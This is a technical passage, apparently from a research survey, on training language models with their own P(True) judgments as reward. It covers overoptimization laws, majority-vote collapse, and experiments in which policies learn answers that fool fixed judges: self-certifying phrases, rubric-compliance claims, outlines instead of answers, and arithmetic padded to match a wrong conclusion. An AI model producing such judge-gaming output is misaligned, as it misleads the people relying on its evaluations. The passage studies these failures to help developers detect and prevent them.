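Here π₀ is the starting model, and the divergence is zero if training leaves its probabilities unchanged. If π₀ assigns two answers a probability of 50% each and training changes this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

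For best-of-n there is a formula. Rank all possible answers by score and let u be the fraction that score lower than a given answer. One random answer has a u spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of n has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

By this formula, the divergence is 0.64 nats when choosing the best of 4 answers, 1.84 for the best of 16, and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. If a model always writes the same answer, choosing among its samples changes nothing, and the true divergence is zero. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) therefore gives the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimator that accounts for how probable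 the chosen answer was before selection.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to chart the rise and fall. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimized policies against the small ones. With d as the square root of the divergence, the true reward gained over the starting policy followed

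$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the small model's errors reverse that rise. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and the gain is gone at d = 5, or 25 nats. Reward models did better when they were larger or had more training data. Policy size hardly affected the peak, which came at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

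Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a limit found with one method doesn't carry over to another. Papers also differ in whether they report divergence per token or per answer, and 0.01 nats per token is 3 nats over a 300-token answer.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is a recent revision that accounts for the amount of data used to train the judge. It derives that the achievable gain grows as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence allowed. The law closely fitted the paper's experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model served as the ground truth and the reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It implies that K should grow only with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3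 more nats of divergence. The law sets no limit for an untuned P(True) judge, which isn't trained on comparisons. If a developer tunes the judge on labelled comparisons, the law implies that the justified length of a run grows only slowly with the number of labels.

### Why the same judge helps first and harms later

A small calculation reproduces the whole curve with a judge that never changes. If training maximizes the average reward r minus β times the divergence from π₀, the best policy has a known form, which He and colleagues use as the basis of their analysis:

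$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

When the reward is log P(Yes) and a KL penalty of strength β keeps the policy near the starting model π₀, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀ multiplied by P(Yes) to the power 1/β. A smaller β puts more pressure on the policy to favor answers the judge scores highly, and a longer run with little or no penalty moves the policy in much the same direction. For example, a question might have three possible answers. The starting model writes the correct one 30% of the time, and the judge scores it 0.80. It writes a common wrong answer 69.9% of the time, which scores 0.60, and a strange wrong answer the remaining 0.1% of the time, which scores 0.99.

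| Pressure (1/β) | Correct answer | Common wrong answer | Strange wrong answer | Average P(True) | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% | 0.1% | 0.66 | 0 |
| 5 | 64% | 35% | 0.6% | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 86% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 80% | 0.6% | 19% | 0.83 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.98 | 6.4 |

At first, training mostly reflects the judge's correct ranking of the two common answers, and accuracy nearly triples. Then the model shifts toward the one answer that the judge badly overrates, and accuracy falls. The average score rises throughout the table, so it doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall.

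The turning point, where the strange answer overtakes the correct one, depends on how rare the strange answer is and how far its score exceeds the correct answer's. Here it comes at a pressure of log(0.300/0.001) / log(0.99/0.80), which is about 27. If the strange answer were ten times rarer, the turning point would come at about 38, so rarity delays it only modestly, at least in this calculation, where the policy explores every answer. In a real run, the policy has to write the strange answer before training can reinforce it, and only about one in 170 groups of six answers would contain it, which may be why runs look healthy for so long.

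### Sharpening: when the reward is the model's own preference

Rewards for agreement and token certainty fail for a simpler reason. They amplify what the model already prefers, an effect researchers call *sharpening*.

Majority voting rewards only the most common answer, so the formula above multiplies that answer's weight by the same factor in each round. Suppose the factor is 2, and the model answers 12 to one question 60% of the time and 15 the other 40%. Over three rounds, the share of 12 rises from 60% to 75%, 86% and then 92%. The shares change in the same way whichever answer is correct, so accuracy on this question rises from 60% to 92% if the correct answer is 12 and falls from 40% to 8% if it is 15.

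He et al. prove that the probability of a model's majority answer converges to 1, provided that this answer stays the same and every update raises its probability. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with a reward for certainty. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

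Adding randomness doesn't fix the case where the model favors the wrong answer. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike doesn't change which answers are more likely than others, so it can keep 15 among the samples but can't make 15 more likely than 12.

The effect of training on average accuracy across a dataset depends on how often the model's favored answer is right. With the 60–40 split on every question, if the favored answer is right on 70 questions out of 100, average accuracy starts at 54% and rises toward 70%. If it is right on only 30, average accuracy starts at 46% and falls toward 30%.

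Unlike a majority vote, P(True) can favor an answer that isn't the most common one. In the three-answer example, the correct answer began in the minority and still rose to 86%. But a P(True) judge can also reward rare wrong answers that would never win a vote.

### How long agreement and certainty rewards last

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to match the majority vote among 32 of its own answers to each problem. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy on separate tests rose as fast as it did with training on true answers, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then fell. The reward and the divergence from the starting model both jumped when accuracy fell. By the end, the model wrote near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns a perfect agreement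 score.

He and colleagues checked whether better settings could prevent this. They tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, divergence penalty and number of answers for five agreement and certainty rewards. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers very short, since each extra token lowers that probability, while rewards based on average token entropy led to repetition. Performance declined more slowly under majority voting and self-certainty.

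Their one experiment with self-verification went better. Small Qwen3 models trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and judged their own solutions. Around step 200, agreement between the models' judgments and the actual correctness of their solutions dropped, then recovered and settled above 0.5, while true accuracy kept rising. Checking a sum is much easier than finding one, so Countdown is close to the best case for a self-judge, and the result may not generalize to essays or medical advice.

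### Why more problems can bring on the collapse

Sharpening explains why a model gives a wrong favorite answer more often, but not why it would end up giving one answer to every problem. If sharpening acted on each question separately, different questions would keep different answers. Sharpening also doesn't explain another result from He and colleagues, that over 600 steps of majority-vote training, runs on subsets of 32 or 128 problems stayed stable while runs on subsets of 512 or more collapsed.

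Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces both to the weights that all problems share. Consider questions with two possible answers, plus and minus, and a vote among three samples. If the model answers plus with probability p, the average push towards plus is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

If one question has p = 0.6 and another has p = 0.4, their pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel in any weight that affects both questions equally. If random noise then shifts both towards plus, to 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become about +0.068 and −0.025, so the shared weight moves further towards plus and the shift grows. When the model is confident, starting from 0.9 and 0.1, a similar shift produces a net push back towards minus. The boundary between these two behaviours lies at probabilities of about 0.21 and 0.79.

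Problems leave the unstable range as they sharpen. Weights specific to one problem receive only that problem's share of the training, so sharpening slows as the dataset grows. A shared weight receives the signal from every problem, so its shift doesn't slow. Above a critical number of problems, the shared shift happens before the problems sharpen enough to leave the unstable range. In Ding's simulations, that number rose from 189 to 8,740 when the initial probability of the favored answer was raised from 0.54 to 0.75.

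Ding also trained a small Transformer to compare sums of digits. A version built without the shared direction never collapsed, and putting the direction back made it collapse again. The theory was less good at predicting which networks would collapse. One network that it rated as safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, which is partly a sign that real networks have more shared directions than the theory allows for. Nobody has yet tested the theory on a pretrained language model, or with P(True) as the reward. But it would fit the GSM8K collapse. Every problem in the dataset reinforces a phrase that makes the judge output "Yes" for any solution, so the phrase is a shared direction in the theory's sense.

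### When to stop

The most dependable rule is to measure accuracy on held-out labels at regular checkpoints and keep the best one. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and the checkpoint that scored best on those problems was also close to the best on every other test they used. With a sample of that size, the standard error is nearly 4 points when accuracy is around 50%, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline of a point or two. It makes sense to save every checkpoint and continue for a few more after an apparent peak before returning to the best one.

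The held-out problems should resemble the ones the model will be used on. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems where nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and its scores on two other mathematics tests still rose. A gain on a benchmark therefore doesn't mean the reward was accurate on the training problems.

A developer without enough labels for frequent checks can watch for sudden jumps in reward or divergence and inspect answers by hand when one appears. This is a weaker safeguard, because both quantities climb without a jump in the three-answer example. A temporary drop in the judge's agreement with the truth isn't a sufficient reason to stop training, because the Countdown run recovered from one.

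A divergence limit is useful once you know, from an earlier run with the same method, judge and kind of data, the divergence at which accuracy starts to fall. You still need to find that point if you use a penalty on divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty was equivalent to stopping early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

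Two tests can give some warning before a long run.

- **Best-of-n on labelled questions.** Sample 64 answers to each question and compare the accuracy of the judge's top choice among the first 4, 16 and 64. If accuracy falls as n grows, the judge already fails at about 3 nats. Passing is weaker evidence, because 64 samples would include the strange answer from the example only 6% of the time.
- **A deliberately harsh short run.** He and colleagues trained seven models on majority votes with very small batches and recorded when the reward's accuracy fell below 1%. This took between 14 and 195 steps, and the models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. They describe the test as label-free, but checking the reward's accuracy takes some labels. Whether it predicts anything about a P(True) judge is unknown.

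The choice of training problems also affects how long a run can last. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, measuring ease by how strongly the model's answers agreed, and training stayed stable for three passes through the data. Computing the majority labels once from the starting model, instead of recomputing them at each step, also helped.

Stopping early keeps the accuracy gained so far, but Rentschler and Roberts note that it "does not fix the underlying vulnerability". In the three-answer example, at the best point in the table, the judge still scores the strange answer at 0.99, and the policy already writes it 24 times as often as before training. If training resumes, it continues towards the collapse. Using the same judge for best-of-n on the stopped policy is also risky. The strange answer appears in 6% of 64-answer samples from the starting model but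 in 79% of those from the stopped policy, and the judge picks it whenever it appears. Removing the vulnerability requires changing the reward, for instance by mixing in some true labels.

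## How answers come to fool a judge that stays fixed

The average score a frozen judge gives can rise only if the policy's answers change. Some of the new answers may be better, and others may be wrong in ways the judge misses.

A judge with no answer key can either solve the problem itself and compare results, or look for features that correct answers usually have, such as orderly steps that lead to a definite conclusion. P(True) comes from a single next token, which leaves the judge little room to solve the problem, so surface features probably account for much of the score. These features help the judge catch ordinary mistakes, because muddled answers are more often wrong. But a wrong answer can have the same features, and training then reinforces it just as it would a correct one. Zhou calls the plausible wrong answers that a judge accepts its "false-positive basin". Google DeepMind's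 alignment team similarly argues in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that convincing a judge is often easier than solving the task.

### Where the judge-truth gap comes from

Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the judge's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. The judge accepts a fraction t of the correct answers and a fraction f of the wrong ones, so

$$\text{accepted share} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

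Subtracting the accuracy a gives the judge-truth gap:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t)$$

The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. In the earlier example of ten answers, a was 0.4, t was 1 and f was 0.67, so the gap was 0.6 × 0.67 − 0 = 0.40.

Both t and f depend on the answers being judged as well as on the judge. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time, and its judge accepts every correct answer, 20% of muddled wrong answers and 95% of tidy wrong ones. If half of the policy's mistakes are tidy, f is 0.575 and the gap is 0.46. If training makes 90% of the mistakes tidy without changing the policy's accuracy or the judge, f rises to 0.875 and the gap to 0.70.

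### A policy that gained acceptance without accuracy

Zhou's main experiment looks much like this example. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions and judged them itself. The judge wrote a score between 0 and 1 instead of supplying a next-token probability, and accepted any answer scoring at least 0.5. DPO then trained Qwen3-4B to prefer an accepted answer over a rejected one. Zhou measured the results on 1,319 separate test questions, using an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw.

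Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to an average of 0.938, while accuracy fell from 0.209 to 0.202. The gap between the two was 0.51 before training and 0.735 after, so training added a little under a third of the final gap. The table shows the run in which the judge was fooled least. The table's acceptance rates for correct answers, accepted shares and gaps are calculated from Zhou's figures.

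| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Share of correct answers accepted | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Accepted share of all answers | 0.716 | 0.918 |
| Judge-truth gap | 0.507 | 0.716 |

The judge accepted nearly all correct answers both times, so the whole increase came from wrong ones.

These figures alone don't show that the judge stayed the same. Zhou's appendix describes a "self-judge" that scores the answers in each round, but doesn't specify whether its weights included the previous round's update. If they did, drift could have contributed to the training rewards in later rounds. But in a separate test, Zhou used a copy of the judge saved before training to score the policy's wrong answers from before and after training, on a sample of 128 questions. The share it accepted rose from 0.65 to 0.89.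 In the same test, the share rose from 0.44 to 0.93 with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.60 to 0.89 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The judge's weights were identical in both measurements, so the increases must come from changes in the answers that fooled the judge.

The way Zhou built the training pairs helps explain why acceptance could rise without accuracy rising too. At the starting rates in the table, 28% of accepted answers are correct and about 97% of rejected answers are wrong. If these rates held within each question, about 70% of the pairs would contain two wrong answers. Such a pair teaches the policy which kind of mistake the judge accepts, but nothing about arithmetic.

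Zhou also ran a control with the same data and training method, but used the answer key to choose the preferred answers. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the gap moved by less than 0.01. In the matching run with the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. The control shows that the judge's reward caused the inflation, and that DPO alone did not. It also shows that there was little accuracy to gain, so the flat accuracy under the judge's reward is only weak evidence that such a reward can't teach mathematics. Rentschler and Roberts's policy also started near 30% on GSM8K, and it learned a great deal from its own judgments before the late collapse.

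### Judges that took no part in the training

If the policy had only found quirks of its own judge, other models should have rejected the new mistakes. Zhou gave the answers from before and after training to four other judges, none of which had supplied reward. The true-positive rates below were again calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Correct answers accepted, before → after |
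|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model as the policy) | 0.651 → 0.906 | 0.964 → 0.965 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 → 0.833 | 0.945 → 0.935 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 → 0.766 | 0.946 → 0.931 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 → 0.918 | 0.971 → 0.969 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.568 | 0.750 → 0.650 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers than before, including one with more than three times as many parameters as the policy. This is further evidence of fooling, because training did not change these judges. The effect was much weaker on Llama. Llama's discrimination fell from 0.27 to 0.08, but more than half of that fall came from rejecting correct answers more often.

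Zhou attributes the transfer to a shared sense of what looks plausible. After training, judges from all three families (Qwen, Gemma and Llama) accepted 581 of roughly 1,050 wrong answers. If the three had judged independently at the rates in the table, they would all have accepted about 497. The excess is real but modest, and most of the agreement reflects how lenient each judge was. Still, on 117 questions, all three accepted a wrong answer after training when none had accepted the policy's earlier answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, likewise found that policies trained against fixed judges can learn answers that also fool stronger judges.

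Agreement from a second model is therefore weak evidence for a developer that training has worked. Zhou tried several defences that kept the same kind of judging, including panels of judges, and they failed. Making the judge commit to its own answer first worked much better.

### Choosing among sixteen programs

Best-of-n can produce the same kind of gap without any training, so the judge has no chance to drift. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench and judge them without running them. Hidden unit tests supplied the ground truth. The gap was 0.20 with one program per problem and 0.59 when the judge chose among 16 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.67). The share of chosen programs that passed the tests barely moved, from 0.27 to 0.29, so the share the judge accepted must have risen from about 0.47 to 0.88. The model could reason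 at length, so suppressed reasoning can't explain the result.

It may seem odd that the judge helped so little, because it did tell right programs from wrong ones to some extent. In a separate test on single programs, it accepted about 88% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, show that if a model keeps sampling until a judge accepts, accuracy approaches the judge's *precision*, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct:

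$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

With an accuracy of 0.30, the precision here is about 0.46. Sampling should have produced a pass rate much closer to 46% than 29%, even if the two tests counted slightly different sets of programs.

This is probably because the judge could tell easy problems from hard ones better than it could tell good programs from bad ones for the same problem. Suppose a model always solves one problem and never solves another, and its judge accepts every program for the first and half of those for the second. Precision over all the programs is two thirds, but sampling more programs leaves accuracy at one half, because every program for the second problem is wrong. The judge will still accept one of them, usually within a few attempts. Precision therefore predicts what selection will achieve only if it is measured within each problem.

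The judge's prompt also affected the gap. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the same 1,920 programs with a strict prompt, it rejected too many, and the gap after choosing among 16 was −0.11. A more lenient prompt raised the gap to 0.72. Llama was not a useful judge of code with either prompt, because it accepted or rejected almost everything. A small gap after a change of prompt can therefore mean that the judge has become stricter without getting better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

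### Where the effect was weak or absent

The large gap on GSM8K came from an artificial setting. To leave plenty of wrong answers for training to act on, Zhou switched off the policy's reasoning and made it return a short structured record with its final answer and a brief trace of its work. This kept accuracy near 20%. The same model solves about 93% of these problems when it works out its own answer as a judge. Other settings gave very different gaps.

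| Setting | Accuracy before training | 1 − accuracy | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning, on a variant of GSM8K | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Zhou reports that the gap never exceeded 1 − accuracy, which Zhou calls a "falsifiable" upper bound. When the gap and accuracy are measured on the same answers, this bound holds for any judge, because the gap is the accepted share minus accuracy and the accepted share can't exceed 100%. Zhou's table uses accuracy from before training, which makes the bound a real prediction, but only that accuracy won't fall much.

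How close the gap comes to the limit can be informative. If the judge accepts all correct answers, the gap divided by 1 − accuracy is exactly the false-positive rate, so a gap close to the limit means that the judge accepts nearly every mistake. It doesn't show whether training caused this, because a judge that accepts every answer reaches the limit before training begins.

Zhou's run with reasoning, which lasted two rounds and used one random seed, had a gap of only 0.086, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The gap was small because the policy made few mistakes, so it could widen if accuracy fell. Rentschler and Roberts' policy had passed 90% accuracy before it collapsed, so a developer can't infer from a small gap at peak accuracy that the gap will stay small.

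Zhou found no sign that answers fooled the judge on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The gap there was negative, meaning the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect when it served as both policy and judge. It initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B. Zhou takes this to mean that a strict judge leaves the policy less to exploit. That's plausible, but initial strictness isn't a dependable safeguard. Among the Qwen models tested with a frozen copy, the 8-billion-parameter judge began as the strictest, at 0.44, and ended as the most lenient, at 0.93.

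With Gemma-3-12B, the result depended on the random seed. In three of five runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. The other two runs showed no inflation. One run without inflation is therefore poor evidence that a setup is safe, and a developer with the resources should repeat the run with several seeds. Extra rounds don't appear to be a substitute, because when Zhou continued the Qwen3-4B runs to five rounds, acceptance stayed near 0.9 and accuracy remained roughly flat.

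### What fooling answers look like

The most recognisable form is an answer that includes claims of its own correctness. In output from late in their long run, Rentschler and Roberts found stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and constant repetition of the final number. They compare the judge's response to *acquiescence bias*, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given.

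In one of their examples, a customer has ordered $15 of food and needs to spend $18 for free delivery, so the correct answer is 3. The policy gave the answer 12 before doing any calculation, then gave the cost of the order as $18, and finally wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. The steps are laid out like a solution, but the last one just inserts the 12 that the policy had already given. A judge that compares the conclusion with the text above it will find that they agree.

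That run had a live judge, so some of these phrases may have worked because the judge had changed. But Rentschler and Roberts saw similar templates when they averaged the live judge's score with those of three frozen models from other families. Most of the judges endorsed the templates, which suggests the wording itself was persuasive.

When a task has no single right answer, the policy can make more claims about its answer. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on scientific questions, and a separate, fixed Qwen3-32B judged the answers against a *rubric*, a weighted list of things that a good answer should contain. Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the policy described one without giving it, claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria," and the judge gave it full marks.

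After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the answers. Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. The average score over all the answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Some of that fall may come from stricter grading in general, since the new prompt demanded more evidence for every point. Under the original grading, all eight answers received full marks in 41% of the groups, so training couldn't use the rubric score to favor any of them.

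The policy probably picked up these claims before reinforcement learning, when it learned to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximize its score. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of those answers already contained claims of compliance, which the reward then made more common. When the policy was instead trained by a second method, in which it wrote its own text and learned from the larger model's next-token probabilities, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers after reinforcement learning. This fits the explanation, although the two methods differ in other ways. It would be sensible to search the starting model's answers for self-praise before using a judge's score as the reward.

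Removing the instruction to maximize the score didn't solve the problem. In another run without that instruction, the policy learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote notes such as "Provide a quantitative example" and "Discuss the performance implications", and received 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for lists of such notes flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

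A search for suspicious phrases can catch a form of fooling that somebody has already seen, but it would miss Zhou's fooling answers. The wrong answers that Qwen3-4B's judge accepted after training were neatly structured and shorter on average than those it had accepted before, and they contained arithmetic mistakes that can only be found by checking the arithmetic. Length isn't a reliable sign in either direction, because Gemma's output grew longer in the three runs with inflation, where 40% to 44% of answers hit the length limit, up from 14%.

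### Why a model accepts its own mistakes

When the same model writes and judges answers, it uses the same knowledge for both tasks. If it has learned a false fact or a faulty method, it may rely on that error both to write an answer and to approve it.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that answers can come to fool a fixed judge without any weight updates. GPT-3.5 judged 23 college application essays, then rewrote each one five times in response to its own feedback. Human readers scored every version with the same rubric. The model's scores climbed well above the human scores, which were falling by the final rewrite. Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and the judge relied on the same shortcuts because they were the same model.

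But their own comparisons show that sharing the same weights was not enough to inflate the scores, and the shared conversation seems to have been essential. The judge's scores differed clearly from the human scores when author and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when one saw more than the other. GPT-3.5 also stayed close to the human scores when it judged each essay alone, without the earlier conversation. A P(True) judge usually sees only the question and the finished answer, which is closer to the condition where the scores agreed. It therefore makes sense to keep the policy's drafts and the judge's earlier comments out of the judging prompt.

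Lu and colleagues looked for the effect on a larger scale, with 21 judges and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku puzzles to questions on science and social science. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Keeping only the answers a judge accepted raised the share of correct answers least when models judged their own.

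This pattern could arise even if the judge doesn't favor familiar text. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain are likely to be on harder problems, where any judge would struggle. The model may also have checked its answer already. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models, against 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that misses a mistake on its first check will often miss it again on a second. Under either explanation, the consequence for training is much the same: the judge performs worst on the mistakes that its own policy still makes.

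Zhou's results suggest that sharing a model explains only part of this. Even before training, Gemma accepted more of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers than Qwen3-4B did. Training then raised acceptance most among the three Qwen judges, by 20 to 26 points, compared with 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. Gemma's rate had less room to rise, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of what made the answers convincing was specific to Qwen models and some also worked on other models.

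#### Confident mistakes

Tan, Yuan and colleagues explain in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) how such errors can reinforce themselves. They mainly analyze majority voting. They measure the error in a reward as the average difference between the reward each answer receives and the reward it deserves. When the majority answer is correct, every attempt gets the right reward, so the error is zero. When it is wrong, the error is the share of attempts that gave the majority answer plus the share that gave the correct one.

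Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 are correct. If 6 agree on one wrong answer and the other 6 are scattered across other wrong answers, the vote rewards the 6 that agree instead of the 4 that are correct. This makes 10 of the 16 rewards wrong, an error of 0.63. If all 12 wrong attempts agree, every reward is wrong and the error is 1. The rewards are least accurate where the model is most confident in a mistake, and each update makes it more confident in that mistake.

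A judge could break this loop because it doesn't count votes. Tan and colleagues found that a judge's rewards followed the policy's answer frequencies less closely overall, but could still match them closely on wrong answers. This finding is the most direct link between their theory and P(True), though they used judging only as a baseline. Training on the judge's verdicts had mixed results, shown here as average accuracy in percent.

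| Model and training problems | Before | Judge | Majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition mathematics | 25.7 | 13.4 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed mathematics | 13.5 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 41.5 | 48.3 | 57.4 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 30.7 | 41.7 | 48.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge and reasoning | 48.7 | 52.8 | 54.1 | 56.4 |

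The judge's reward helped in three settings and hurt in two, both on harder mathematics. It did worse than majority voting in all five. Training on a judge's reward can therefore leave a model worse than no training, but these averages can't distinguish fooling the judge from drift.

Tan and colleagues also tested which does more damage, rewarding wrong answers or failing to reward correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic with majority voting and used true answers to correct some of the rewards. Accuracy reached 57.6% without corrections, 75.4% when they removed the reward from 30% of the wrong answers that had received one, and 96.0% when they removed it from all of them. Rewarding every correct answer that had gone unrewarded gave 74.8%, about the same as removing 30% of the undeserved rewards.

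Part of this difference arises because a wrong majority always includes at least as many attempts as the correct minority. But undeserved rewards still did more harm in a separate experiment that held the total amount of error constant. An undeserved reward pushes the policy towards a particular mistake, while a missed reward mainly weakens the push towards the right answer. A developer who can check only a few answers by hand should therefore start with those the judge accepts.

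## Whether a judge that shares the policy's weights gets worse

A policy can learn to fool a judge that never changes, so shared weights can't explain all the damage. Direct comparisons of a frozen judge with a live one, which shares the policy's weights as they change, have given mixed results. The live judge did worse with an image generator, about the same on school mathematics, and better when the reward was the model's certainty rather than its judgment of whether something was true.

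### A controlled comparison on an image generator

Chen and Pan ran the best-controlled comparison, but they used an image-generating model, Scale-RAE, so their numbers may not apply to text. After Scale-RAE generates an image from a prompt, its language-model part reads the image's internal representation and answers whether the image matches the prompt. The reward is the raw score for "Yes", which closely resembles P(True).

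They tested two kinds of judge, each with live and with frozen weights. One judge answered the question about the prompt. The other added noise to a finished image and scored how well the model could remove it, which measures the model's confidence in the image without asking about the prompt. They ran each of the four combinations with five random seeds. The table shows the change in points on GenEval, the independent test of whether images match their prompts.

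| What the judge scores | Frozen judge | Live judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the image matches the prompt | −7.6 | −9.4 |
| How well the model removes added noise | −0.3 | −0.2 |

In the noise-removal runs, which served as a control, images became much less varied, but GenEval scores barely changed and sharing weights made no clear difference. With the prompt-matching judge, images stayed varied and looked normal but matched their prompts less well. In one example, a white truck became a van. A general loss of variety therefore doesn't explain the losses in the top row, and not every self-generated reward causes them.

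The live judge had also deteriorated. Chen and Pan tested both judges on their *fixed probe set*, 300 pairs of good and bad images that they had collected before training. The frozen judge's AUC stayed at 0.812, while the live judge's fell to a median of 0.630, with all five seeds ending between 0.610 and 0.669. The live judge preferred the wrong image in about 19% of pairs before training and about 37% afterwards.

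The live judge got worse on both easy and difficult cases. Its AUC fell to 0.585 on near misses, where the bad image weakly matched the prompt, to 0.653 on images that didn't fit the prompt, and to 0.662 on images spoiled by noise. No gradient passed through the score, so the decline was a side effect of training the policy.

#### How much of the loss came from drift

Most of the loss on GenEval occurred even with a frozen judge, which couldn't drift. Scores fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the live one. The split was similar on DPG-Bench, another test of prompt matching, where the losses were 3.0 and 3.9 points. The 1.8-point difference on GenEval could also be due to chance variation between runs, since standard errors for the other trained models in the paper are around 1 point.

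Drift accounts for a larger share of the loss on another measure. Chen and Pan also scored the images with a panel of three outside models built to predict human preferences. In a separate set of runs, the panel's average fell by 1.19 standardized units with a live judge and by 0.58 with a frozen one, so about half of the loss with a live judge depended on sharing weights. In the main experiment, the judge's scores and the panel's scores moved further apart in each of the five live runs than in any of the five frozen runs. If sharing weights made no difference, the chance of that result would be 1 in 252. The evidence that drift occurred is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much it lowered GenEval scores.

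The separate runs also included two setups between a live judge and a frozen one. In one, the judge used a running average of the policy's weights, which lags behind the policy. In the other, it followed the policy for 250 steps and then stopped changing.

| Weights used for scoring | Loss of AUC on the fixed probe set | Change in the outside panel's score |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.18 | −1.19 |
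| Running average of the policy | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| Policy after 250 steps, then frozen | 0.056 | −0.54 |
| Starting model | 0 | −0.58 |

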